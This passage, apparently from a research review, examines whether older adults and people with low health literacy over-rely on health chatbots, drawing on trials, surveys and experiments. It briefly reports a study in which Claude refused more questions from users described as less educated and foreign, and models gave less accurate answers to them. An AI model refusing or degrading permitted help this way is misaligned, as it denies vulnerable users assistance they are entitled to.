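Clear wording probably raises trust, although Shekar and colleagues did not test this directly. The three kinds of answer in their study ranked in the same order for understanding and trust, and Zhang and Kim found that people tended to rate online health information more highly when it was easy to understand. In Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), 142 people trusted health information from a language model more than information from health professionals, regardless of how the source was labelled. Differences in wording or content may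 explain this.

Answers that are easier to read can even be less accurate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With Gemini, however, laypeople had more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate.

Simple wording matters most to people who struggle with reading, since they may be unable to act on a complicated answer. It lets them follow both right and wrong answers they would otherwise have missed. Clearer writing alone therefore raises overall reliance more than it helps people tell good advice from bad. Shekar and colleagues can't show how strong the effect is in older adults or people with low health literacy, because most of their participants were between 18 and 49 and they did not compare people by health literacy.

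### When checking is worth the trouble

People rarely check chatbot answers, whatever their age or literacy. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked its answers. Checking was more common with search engines, health websites and even social media.

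Whether a check is worth making depends on more than its cost. A sensible user would check when

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × harm from the error > cost of checking

Suppose following a wrong answer would, on average, do as much harm as losing ten hours. The retired nurse from earlier thinks 5% of answers are wrong and would find 80% of errors by reading her medicine's leaflet, so reading it is worth up to 24 minutes of her time (0.05 × 0.8 × 600 minutes). The 35-year-old man who struggles with reading would find only 20% of errors that way, so reading the leaflet is worth up to six minutes of his time, but it might take him 40. He would gain little for the effort of reading it.

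If a pharmacist would catch 80% of errors, a ten-minute call is worth 24 minutes to this user too, so he gains by making it. Older people with frequent appointments can check with even less effort by asking at the next one, as long as the question can wait. The premise is therefore more convincing when checking means more reading than when users can ask somebody.

Distrust also matters in the formula. If the man thought 20% of answers were wrong, even the leaflet would be worth 24 minutes. So people who find checking difficult might still check more than others if they are more suspicious.

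### Rejecting advice instead of accepting it

People who can't judge a chatbot's answers can still ignore them, wait for their doctor or never ask a chatbot at all. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a 2026 paper, notes that patients often still treat physicians as the main authority even after looking things up online. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study similarly trusted information more when its label named a human professional, even if a language model had written it.

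In Yun and Bickmore's survey, 30 of the 63 chatbot users said they had followed the advice, a lower proportion than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Some of the others may have asked a question that called for no action, such as what a word meant. But few people had checked the advice, and fewer than half had followed it, so not checking advice does not always mean accepting it.

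The best evidence on what people do with a chatbot's suggestions comes from an Oxford University trial run between August and October 2024 and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

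Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
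| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most half of the participants who saw one included it in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, while participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were relevant. Participants therefore rejected many of the suggestions, but chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's list at random. This low sensitivity and frequent underreliance are not what we would expect if people with weak evaluation skills simply accepted what chatbots told them.

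Participants who used a chatbot chose the right course of action at most 44.2% of the time, about as often as those who used their normal sources. Participants using their normal sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The chatbot's tone persuaded some participants. One explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident. Another participant held back a detail from the scenario and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. A person with poor reading skills could do the same by asking, "What else would I notice if that were the cause?" and comparing the answer with a symptom they haven't mentioned.

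These results are about UK adults in general. The researchers chose a sample that resembled the national population and asked about education and English fluency, but did not test health literacy. Participants came from an online research platform, so people who rarely use computers were probably missing. Because the scenarios were invented, participants could not draw on years of living with the illness.

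### Details that never reach the chatbot

The drop from about 95% to 69% in the Oxford trial happened before anyone had to judge an answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

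Leaving out one detail can have serious consequences. Two people sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of the same bleed around the brain, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. The chatbot recognised the emergency in that conversation but advised the other person to lie down in a dark room.

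Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. One participant steered Llama 3 back to the right explanation after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test by Zada and colleagues in which missing details also caused problems. They gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete descriptions like those people write when trying to diagnose themselves. Expert and non-expert raters both judged only 31% of the 94 answers correct.

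All these models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with current ones. The closest is a Google study by Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. They had 802 US adults talk to a chatbot before a medical appointment. Some used a plain chatbot, and others used a version of the same model that followed set steps, including collecting details about the problem and listing questions for the doctor. Patients preferred the structured version, as did clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating. Both versions received high safety ratings.

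This suggests that a chatbot can make up for some of what users forget to say if its developers design it to ask for missing information. The study doesn't show what ordinary chatbots do, and the recent models that Hua and colleagues tested seldom asked. It also included no planted errors, so it can't show whether people would have noticed any.

Either group could leave out more information than average at this stage, for different reasons. An older person with five illnesses and nine medicines has more to leave out, although long experience may have taught her which facts doctors ask for. Someone with low health literacy may have a shorter medical history but not know that it matters whether a symptom began suddenly. The main results of the Oxford trial don't show whether either group left out more.

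### Does the way people write change the answer?

Chatbots may also give worse answers to people who sound less educated, even when they supply the same facts. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before general-knowledge and science questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little schooling. Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from users described as less educated and foreign, compared with under 4% without a biography. However, people seldom introduce themselves this way, the questions weren't medical, and newer models have since replaced these.

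In a later test, reported in *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) instead altered the patient's writing in nine ways and asked GPT-4 and three other models whether the patient should manage at home. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, every kind of change, including typos, made models 7 to 9% more likely to recommend managing at home.

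The paper's detailed figures are less alarming for typos. With typos, recommendations about home care changed 7 percentage points more often, but changes towards less care rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. Slang and dramatic language had a clearer effect, raising the two rates by 13 and 6.5 points.

A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead found that the models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient's language became more colourful. In cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both wordings, the average drop across several kinds of change was 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for a small DeepSeek model. Wording clearly affects these models, but whether it leads to too little care or too much seems to depend on the model and the test.

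Small models also have trouble with cases told in a patient's voice. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had an AI retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices. Twelve models averaged 63.5% with a clinician's voice, 54.6% when the patient talked about money and work, and 53.1% when the patient talked about family and tradition. When one patient said he did not see phantoms or spirits, meaning he had no hallucinations, eight of 11 models chose a form of dementia known for hallucinations. The retellings in patients' voices were more than twice as long and often added details, so voice may not be the only cause of the lower scores. All the models were also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

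The most relevant test of newer models found a much smaller problem. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk health questions in many versions, in English and Chinese, and put them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some versions suggested low health literacy through less technical and less organised language. Answers to these were 0.12 points worse on a five-point scale of how much useful information was missing. Informal wording alone made no difference. The choice of chatbot mattered more than six times as much, with a difference of 0.79 points between the best and worst models.

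Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in 230 of the answers. The answers to the less literate versions of the questions were correct but left out more, such as a next step or when to see a doctor. Someone could still be harmed by following such an answer, even though this isn't overreliance in the usual sense of trusting wrong advice. The questions were all low-risk, so the results may not hold for emergencies.

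Tests with simulated patients show larger gaps. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps people choose an antidepressant. The chatbot's first choice of medical concept was right 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited literacy. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a simulated patient with low literacy talked about eating too much salt, and the model suggested stomach problems. A more literate version of the patient emphasised rapid weight gain and swelling, and the model responded with a question about breathlessness when lying down, a sign of heart failure.

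The Oxford trial gives a reason to be careful with these results. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, 60.7% of the simulated participants named a relevant condition, a far higher share than among the real ones. Simulated and real users also struggled with different scenarios. A simulated patient with low literacy is an AI model's imitation, and real people with low literacy may write quite differently.

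People can also include a false belief in their question. Zhao and Yang (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* that models may answer incorrectly when a question contains a false health claim. This could affect the retired nurse who believes a vitamin prevents dementia, even though she writes perfectly.

The unstated premise is therefore doubtful, mainly because people give chatbots different facts. Wording seems to matter less with leading models than it did in 2024, at least for simple questions. None of these tests used messages from real people whose health literacy had been measured, and none compared older writers with younger ones.

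### Four predictions

Even if these users are worse at judging answers, they could behave in at least four ways. They might trust chatbot answers more, whether the answers are right or wrong. They might trust chatbots as much as others do overall but be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They might adopt a fixed rule, with some following every answer and others following none. Or they might use chatbots less and therefore see fewer wrong answers.

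The table compares these possibilities, using invented numbers. It assumes that 10% of answers are wrong and that typical users ask 100 questions each.

| | Questions asked | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Sensitivity to accuracy | Number of wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical users | 100 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 4 |
| Higher trust overall | 100 | 95% | 55% | 40 points | 5.5 |
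| Same trust, lower sensitivity | 100 | 77% | 67% | 10 points | 6.7 |
| All-or-nothing trust | 100 | 76% | 76% | 0 points | 7.6 on average |
| Less use | 50 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 2 |

People with higher trust overall follow 91% of the answers they get, while every other group follows 76%. A survey of how much people trust or follow chatbots would therefore identify the higher-trust group but miss the two groups that follow more wrong advice than that group does.

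In the Atlanta study of web pages about HIV, people with low health literacy were worse at telling the good page from the bad one, which fits lower sensitivity. All-or-nothing trust is plausible because a person who can't judge individual answers may fall back on a rule such as "only listen to doctors". Yun and Bickmore's finding that chatbot use for health fell with age gives some support for less use among older people, but the correlation was weak (−.16).

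To separate higher trust from lower sensitivity, researchers would have to show people both right and wrong answers and record which ones they act on. They would also have to show each person several wrong answers to detect all-or-nothing trust, because group averages can hide it. For example, if everyone sees six wrong answers and has a 67% chance of following each one, only about 9% of people will follow all six, compared with 76% if that share of people follow every answer they see.

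An experiment like this can't show whether some people use chatbots less, because it has every participant use one. Researchers would need records of how often people ask chatbots health questions at home and what they do instead. Avoiding chatbots probably makes people safer if they ring a nurse instead, but it may not if they turn to a website selling supplements.

Researchers could test the unstated assumption that people with low health literacy do worse because they judge answers poorly. They could give half the participants identical answers and have the rest describe the problem to a chatbot themselves. If people with low health literacy did worse only in the second group, the difficulty would lie in the conversation rather than in how they judge answers. Including some questions about participants' own long-term illnesses would show how much experience helps. The sample would need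 older and younger people at each level of health literacy, measured with a performance test, to separate the effects of age and literacy.

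## What surveys say about trust and use

Surveys can show whether older people and people with less education use health chatbots less than others do, but not how well calibrated anyone's trust is. The main US polls on chatbot use don't measure health literacy, so education and income are the nearest substitutes.

### Who asks chatbots about health

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* describes a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Pew listed eight health reasons for using a chatbot, such as finding the cause of symptoms or understanding lab results, and 34% of adults said they had ever used one for at least one of these reasons.

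| Group | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 44% |
| Aged 30–49 | 40% |
| Aged 50–64 | 32% |
| Aged 65 and over | 17% |
| High school or less | 23% |
| Some college | 34% |
| College graduates | 44% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Upper income | 48% |

These figures fit the prediction that both groups use chatbots less, but the evidence on education is mixed. KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that about three in ten used AI for health information at least monthly, with little variation by education or income. Pew's figure for people with a high school education or less is lower, even though Pew counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot for the listed reasons, not just monthly users. This is possibly because KFF asked about "AI tools or chatbots", which some people may have taken to include AI summaries in search results.

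Wording also makes it hard to tell how fast use is growing. In October 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,111 US adults how often they get health information from several sources, including "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini". For chatbots, 22% said at least sometimes and another 18% said rarely. The 34% in June 2026 is an increase if the "rarely" group is left out and a decrease if it is included. KFF's figures are a better guide because KFF asked about monthly use both times. The share rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026.

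AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, surveyed 1,031 adults in that age group in February 2026. Among those who used AI, 41% had asked it a health question and 62% said they were likely to do so in the next year. These figures cover only AI users, so they don't describe older people as a whole.

### Two Michigan polls that asked different questions

In February and March 2024, the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging asked 3,379 Americans aged 50 and over, "How much would you trust health information generated by Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" (questionnaire for *Health Literacy*, 2024). 1% answered "very" and 25% "somewhat". The other 74% answered "not very much" (39%) or "not at all" (35%).

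In the National Poll on Healthy Aging, trust in this information was lower among women, people without a college degree, those whose households earned under $60,000 and those who had not seen a health professional for at least a year. This result is now old, from before many of these people had used a chatbot.

In February 2025, the University of Michigan asked 2,883 people aged 50 and over, "How much trust do you have in information generated by AI?" In that survey, part of its National Poll on Healthy Aging, 46% had very little trust or none. The figure a year earlier was 74%, but that question was about health information and the 2025 one wasn't, so the two results don't show that distrust fell.

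The questionnaire for the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025) also began with a broad definition of AI and questions about voice assistants and home security systems. A respondent thinking of Alexa's weather forecasts could reasonably report "some" trust in AI without trusting a chatbot's advice about heart tablets. The answer options differed too. These differences mean the two polls can't show whether older people's trust in AI health information changed.

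In 2025, only 14% of the older people surveyed had ever received health information from AI, by speaking or typing. Of these, 47% thought it was better to get such information from a person, 26% thought the two were about the same, and 10% preferred AI.

### How distrust and use can both be common

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and asked more directly about trust in AI for health. The table compares the answers with those from the Michigan polls and Pew's October 2025 survey.

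| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Poll on Healthy Aging, early 2024 | Adults aged 50 and over | Trust in AI health information | 26% "very" or "somewhat" |
| National Poll on Healthy Aging, February 2025 | Adults aged 50 and over | Trust in AI information in general | 54% "a lot" or "some" |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | People who get health information from chatbots | Accuracy of that information | 18% "extremely" or "very" accurate, 58% "somewhat" |
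| KFF, early 2026 | People who had used AI for physical health in the past year | Trust in AI to provide reliable health information | 69% "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |
| KFF, early 2026 | People who had not | Same | 18% "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |

In Pew's survey, 18% of users think chatbots are accurate, but the share rises to about three quarters if the middle option, "somewhat accurate," is included.

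In KFF's poll, 29% of adults had used AI for physical health. Trust was 69% among these users and 18% among non-users, or about 33% overall (0.29 × 69 + 0.71 × 18). Most Americans can therefore distrust AI health information while millions use it, because those who distrust it and those who use it are largely different people. Only about 9% of adults had used it for physical health without saying they trusted it (0.29 × 31).

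This also affects comparisons between age groups. Suppose that 69% of users and 18% of non-users trusted AI at every age. Given Pew's June 2026 figures for use, 40% of people under 30 and 27% of those 65 and over would trust AI, a gap due entirely to more of the younger group using chatbots. In Pew's earlier survey, older and younger people who got health information from chatbots were about equally likely to call it accurate, which gives some support to this explanation.

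It isn't clear whether trust comes before use or follows from it. People who trust AI are more likely to try it, and those who get useful answers may come to trust it more. People who get a bad answer may also stop using it, so the remaining users would be the more satisfied ones. A single poll can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Another reason for the mismatch may be that people judge a particular answer more favourably than AI in general. That would fit the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, in which participants trusted unlabelled answers from GPT-3 more than doctors' answers. Survey respondents who are asked about AI have no answer to judge, so they have to go by its reputation. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI still used chatbots for health. Among all chatbot health users, 95% found the information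 at least somewhat helpful. People can find an answer helpful without fully trusting it, for instance if it suggests what to ask a doctor.

People also use health chatbots because of cost and limited access to care. Two thirds of Pew's chatbot health users (22% of all adults) said they used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. In KFF's early 2026 poll, 19% of people who had used AI for physical or mental health said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason. People in this position may use a chatbot they don't much trust because they would otherwise get no advice.

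This explanation fits people with low incomes better than it fits older people. Only 6% of KFF's users aged 50 and over gave lack of a provider or appointment as a major reason, compared with 38% of those under 30. For cost, the figures were 12% and 29%. Most Americans get Medicare at 65, which makes care easier to afford. Access isn't the main influence on use overall, since Pew found that use was highest among people with upper incomes.

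Some apparent distrust is about privacy rather than the quality of answers. AARP found that 69% of people aged 50 and over were uncomfortable sharing health information or medical documents with an AI health tool, and called this a gap between use and trust. But someone can believe a chatbot's explanation of cholesterol and still not want to upload a blood test. The most common reason, given by 63%, was that they preferred a doctor to explain their health, and 61% worried that their information would be shared or sold without consent. Privacy concerns don't always stop people from sharing, since KFF found that 65% of those who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool were concerned about its privacy.

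### Who feels able to judge the answers

In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked people how confident they were that they could tell whether health information from AI is true or false. While 56% were confident, only 14% were very confident. Younger people, college graduates and people with incomes of $90,000 or more were more confident. Among people who used AI for health monthly, 69% were confident, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never.

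Older people seem less sure of themselves with AI than with health information in general. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 44% of people aged 65 and over said it was at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information was accurate, compared with 57% of adults under 30 (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*). Perhaps older people were thinking of doctors and leaflets, which they have had decades to learn to judge. These self-ratings can't show which age group would catch more of a chatbot's errors.

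Some of the people who might need the most help are also less likely to find chatbots easy to understand. Among people who got health information from chatbots, 31% of those aged 50 and over found it extremely or very easy to understand, compared with 47% of younger people. The figures were 35% for people without a four-year degree and 52% for those with one. Yet ease of understanding matters more to older people. Among those aged 65 and over, 82% called it extremely or very important in a source of health information, compared with 59% of adults under 30. These figures suggest that many users either don't ask for simpler wording or ask for it and still find the reply difficult.

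### Do people with higher health literacy trust AI more?

*Factors Associated With the Level of Trust in Health Information Robots* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of how trust in health chatbots varies with age and health literacy. It used one-to-one interviews with 30,054 adults across China in the summer of 2023. Participants rated their trust in "AI question-and-answer robots" that provide health information on a scale from 0 to 100. People who rated their own health literacy higher on four questions reported more trust, as did people with at least a junior college education, while older people reported less. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for income, health and many other differences.

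With 30,000 participants, even a tiny link can be statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that health literacy matters much. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which could create a link between two self-ratings. Trust in the robots also rose with self-reported health, social support and anxiety, as one would expect if this habit played a part.

Two other surveys found no link, but neither measured trust in chatbots. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) surveyed 2,039 US adults in mid-2023 about whether their health system, meaning hospitals and clinics, would use AI responsibly. It measured health literacy with a single, error-prone question about how often people needed help with health information. Those who rarely or never needed help had 40% lower odds of trusting their health system than those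 who often or always did, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere from 74% lower to 43% higher.

*Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information* (Matthes, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey that asked 1,990 people aged 16 to 74 in Austria, Denmark, France and Serbia whether they intended to use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for health information. Health literacy was unrelated to this intention in all four countries. The researchers had suggested that health literacy might make people both more open to AI and more aware of its faults, and these effects could cancel out.

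The analysis could also have hidden a link between health literacy and intention to use AI, because it adjusted for how useful people expected AI to be, one of the strongest predictors of intention. If higher health literacy makes people expect a chatbot to be more useful, and that expectation makes them want to use it, the adjustment removes part of health literacy's effect.

Recruitment may also explain part of the disagreement. Matthes and colleagues surveyed an online panel invited by email, whereas Zhao and colleagues used interviewers, who could give limited help with the questionnaire. Online panels tend to miss people with the weakest reading or computer skills, and those who do join may be unusually willing to trust a chatbot.

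An online survey could miss a real link between health literacy and trust. Suppose, in a made-up case, that 50% of people with high health literacy trust chatbots. Among people with low health literacy, 40% are comfortable online and half of these trust chatbots, but only 10% of the remaining 60% do. Trust in the whole low-literacy group is then 26% (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10). If researchers recruited only the comfortable 40% of that group, they would find 50% trust in both groups and conclude that health literacy and trust were not linked.

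A recent Irish survey had large gaps in its sample. Byrne, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Health literacy and trust in health information sources in Ireland*, recruited 448 adults through the online research platform Prolific in March 2025. Nobody was 80 or over, nobody had left education before secondary school, and 74% had a university degree. The researchers gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups, which raised the share with only secondary education from about 10% to 35%, but weighting can't make up for groups with no respondents at all.

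Participants answered the Health Literacy Questionnaire and named the sources they trusted most and least. Older participants scored higher on feeling understood by health professionals, dealing with them and finding their way around the health system. People with two or more chronic conditions scored lower on most scales. Participants most often named health professionals and official sources as trusted, while 61% named social media as the least trusted. Only eight people (1.8%) mentioned AI tools, too few to compare by health literacy. The share who used AI may have been higher, since people often leave out sources that a questionnaire doesn't list.

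## Who follows chatbot advice and who checks it

Researchers have to look at what people do with advice, or at least what they say they would do, to find out who relies on chatbots too much. Several studies since late 2023 have done this, either with older adults or while recording participants' health literacy. Most asked what people intended to do, and only a few included wrong advice.

### Stopping a medicine on an app's advice

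In *Investigating Older Adults' Perceptions of AI Tools for Medication Decisions*, Vordenberg, Nichols and colleagues surveyed 1,245 Americans aged 65 and over in December 2023 and January 2024. Participants imagined that they had taken low-dose aspirin, ranitidine for heartburn, and the statin simvastatin for years. They read a reason to consider stopping each one, such as aspirin's risk of bleeding. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they would be to stop if the advice came from each of five sources, including three imaginary AI apps.

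The table shows the range across the three medicines. "Leaning towards stopping" means a rating of 4 or more.

| Source of the advice | "Extremely likely" to stop | Leaning towards stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Own doctor | 60–69% | 91–95% |
| Pharmacist who can't see the patient's records | 18–29% | 64–74% |
| AI app, with the doctor's approval | 15–23% | 52–60% |
| AI app that reads the patient's records | 9–17% | 41–50% |
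| AI app that asks the patient questions | 10–16% | 39–48% |

Few older people were ready to stop a medicine immediately on an app's advice, but between 39% and 60% were inclined to stop, depending on the app and the medicine. Even with the doctor's approval, the app had less influence than a pharmacist who knew nothing about the patient's history.

People with higher health literacy were less likely to stop on an app's advice and more likely to stop on a doctor's. Health literacy was measured with a single question about how confident people were filling out medical forms. Each step up the five-point scale went with 15 to 19% lower odds of following an app and 19% higher odds of following a doctor. If 40% of the most confident people would stop on the question-asking app's advice, about 58% of the least confident would. However, only 65 participants (5%) chose the bottom two answers, so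 the estimate for people with the lowest literacy is based mostly on other participants' answers.

These odds also compare people who are equally confident with technology. Confidence with apps raised the odds of following the question-asking app by 39%, and people who find medical forms hard may well find apps hard too, in which case the two effects would partly cancel out. People with a degree trusted the idea of an AI medicines app more than people without one. Education and confidence with forms are both often used in place of a health literacy test, but here they gave opposite results.

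The apps' advice to stop the medicines wasn't clearly wrong, so following it wasn't overreliance. As Vordenberg and colleagues note, guidelines don't recommend aspirin for older people without heart disease, and ranitidine left the US market in 2020 because it contained a probable carcinogen. The case for stopping simvastatin is weaker. For at least aspirin and ranitidine, people with low health literacy who would have followed the app were choosing well, while people with high health literacy who would have ignored it relied on it too little. The survey doesn't show how either group would respond to bad advice.

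People may also respond differently to a real chatbot than they say they would to an imaginary app. In *Public use of ChatGPT for medication information in Saudi Arabia*, a survey of 475 adults, about a third reported changing how they used their medicines, which suggests that some people act on this kind of advice. The changes could range from taking a tablet with food to stopping it altogether, so the figure doesn't measure overreliance either.

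### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In August 2025, Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about five health problems (*But it sounded confident*, 2026). For each problem, two answers were right and one was wrong. The table shows how many participants agreed that each answer was accurate.

| Health problem | Right answers judged accurate | Wrong answer judged accurate |
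|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 79% and 87% | 27% |
| Rash | 65% and 86% | 22% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 80% and 70% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 73% and 76% | 11% |
| Child with a high fever | 75% and 62% | 17% |

On average, participants accepted 75% of the right answers and 23% of the wrong ones, a gap of 53 percentage points. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3's answers, the gap was only 8 points. The choice of errors probably explains much of this difference. Few people believed the wrong answer about heartburn, that it is never dangerous and the user should ignore it. Over a third accepted the wrong answer about the headache, that it came from eye strain or dehydration, which sounds reasonable. Neither gap is therefore a general measure of how well people detect errors. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician.

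Accuracy had a large effect on trust, with wrong answers rated two points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale. Age and health literacy had no significant effect, but the study provides little evidence about older adults or people with low health literacy. The researchers sought participants aged 18 to 65, and only 19 were 55 or over, so the sample included few older adults as researchers usually define them. Health literacy was again measured by a single self-rating, and only six people said they were not confident about understanding health information. The results are compatible with the least confident people trusting answers 1.2 points more than the most confident, which would be more than half the effect of accuracy. The analysis also compared only average trust, so it could have missed differences in how much accuracy affected people's trust.

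The chatbot's tone made little difference. Participants thought it sounded fairly confident whether its wording was assertive or tentative. They rated all five wrong answers as sounding less confident than any of the right ones, so they may have been reacting more to the content of the answers than to their wording.

People also judge advice by whether they expected it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) gave 1,502 US adults aged 18 to 99 advice attributed to a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of the advice matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Other advice was surprising but accurate, such as treating acid reflux when the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants found the surprising advice less credible, especially about chest pain, and whether advice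 was surprising affected its credibility at least as much as its supposed source did.

Doubting a chatbot that plays down chest pain is often sensible, even if it leads someone to reject a correct answer. But judging advice by expectations also leads people to accept wrong advice that matches them, like the answer about eye strain. Landrum and colleagues did not include wrong advice or compare people by health literacy, so it isn't clear whether those with less medical knowledge rely more on their expectations.

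*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) reports the most informative experiment with less educated participants, who were 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. Workers in this role are typically women with a high school education and limited training. The participants tried four chatbot versions that gave the same health information in different voices, and the experiment measured whether they followed correct advice and resisted incorrect advice.

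The workers preferred a version of the chatbot that told stories about colleagues, but they often trusted its mistakes, even though they deal with health problems every day. They least liked a version that used the health department's formal voice, but it made them pause and cross-check its answers. A chatbot that users enjoy may therefore be worse for their judgement.

The study had no comparison group with more schooling, so it can't show whether education explains the result. The researchers didn't select workers by health literacy, and a high school education would be above average in some of the groups discussed earlier. Patients at home may also lack health workers' professional reasons for following official-sounding advice.

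### Does habit matter more than health literacy?

Frequent users might become worse at noticing errors because they stop looking for them. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, tested this with 338 American students and 563 online workers. Each person saw a patient's hospital discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half of the AI versions were faithful to the original. The researchers planted errors in the others, in three places for the students and six for the online workers. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 and reported how much they habitually depended on AI.

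Both samples trusted the correct versions more, but the difference shrank as dependence rose. Among online workers with average dependence, trust in the correct version was 0.20 points higher. The gap was 0.66 points (0.20 + 0.46) for those one point lower on the dependence scale. Those one point higher trusted the wrong version 0.26 points more (0.20 − 0.46 = −0.26). That reversal may come from fitting a straight line to the data, so it isn't good evidence that more dependent people prefer errors. The shrinking difference is more credible because it appeared in both experiments.

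Putting key passages in bold in some versions did not make participants' trust better matched to accuracy, even though they could have compared each bold passage with the original beside it. For the online workers, the bold passages included all six planted errors.

These results don't prove that depending on AI weakens people's judgement, because the researchers measured dependence but could not assign it. People may come to depend on AI because they already find answers hard to judge. People who tend to agree with any statement would also score high on dependence and report high trust whichever version they saw, which would look like low sensitivity to accuracy. Only about 1% of the online workers gave the same answer to every statement on a scale, but a milder tendency to agree could still have contributed to the results.

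Other evidence on habit is mixed. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that regular use predicted trust in chatbot information better than anything else in the survey. Older adults trusted health answers somewhat more than younger people did, but age had a much smaller effect than use. The large Chinese survey described earlier found less trust among older people. But in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, people who had never asked a chatbot for medical advice trusted the answers slightly more than those who had, though this could be due to chance.

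Habit may therefore matter more than health literacy, but nobody has tested the two together. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure health literacy, and 97% of their online workers had at least a bachelor's degree. Only 19 of the 563 were over 50, and none of the students were over 40. If habit is the main danger, many older people currently have some protection because they use chatbots less, but it would fade as they used them more. Low health literacy could also help form the habit, if people who struggle with leaflets turn to chatbots more and more because they find them easier.

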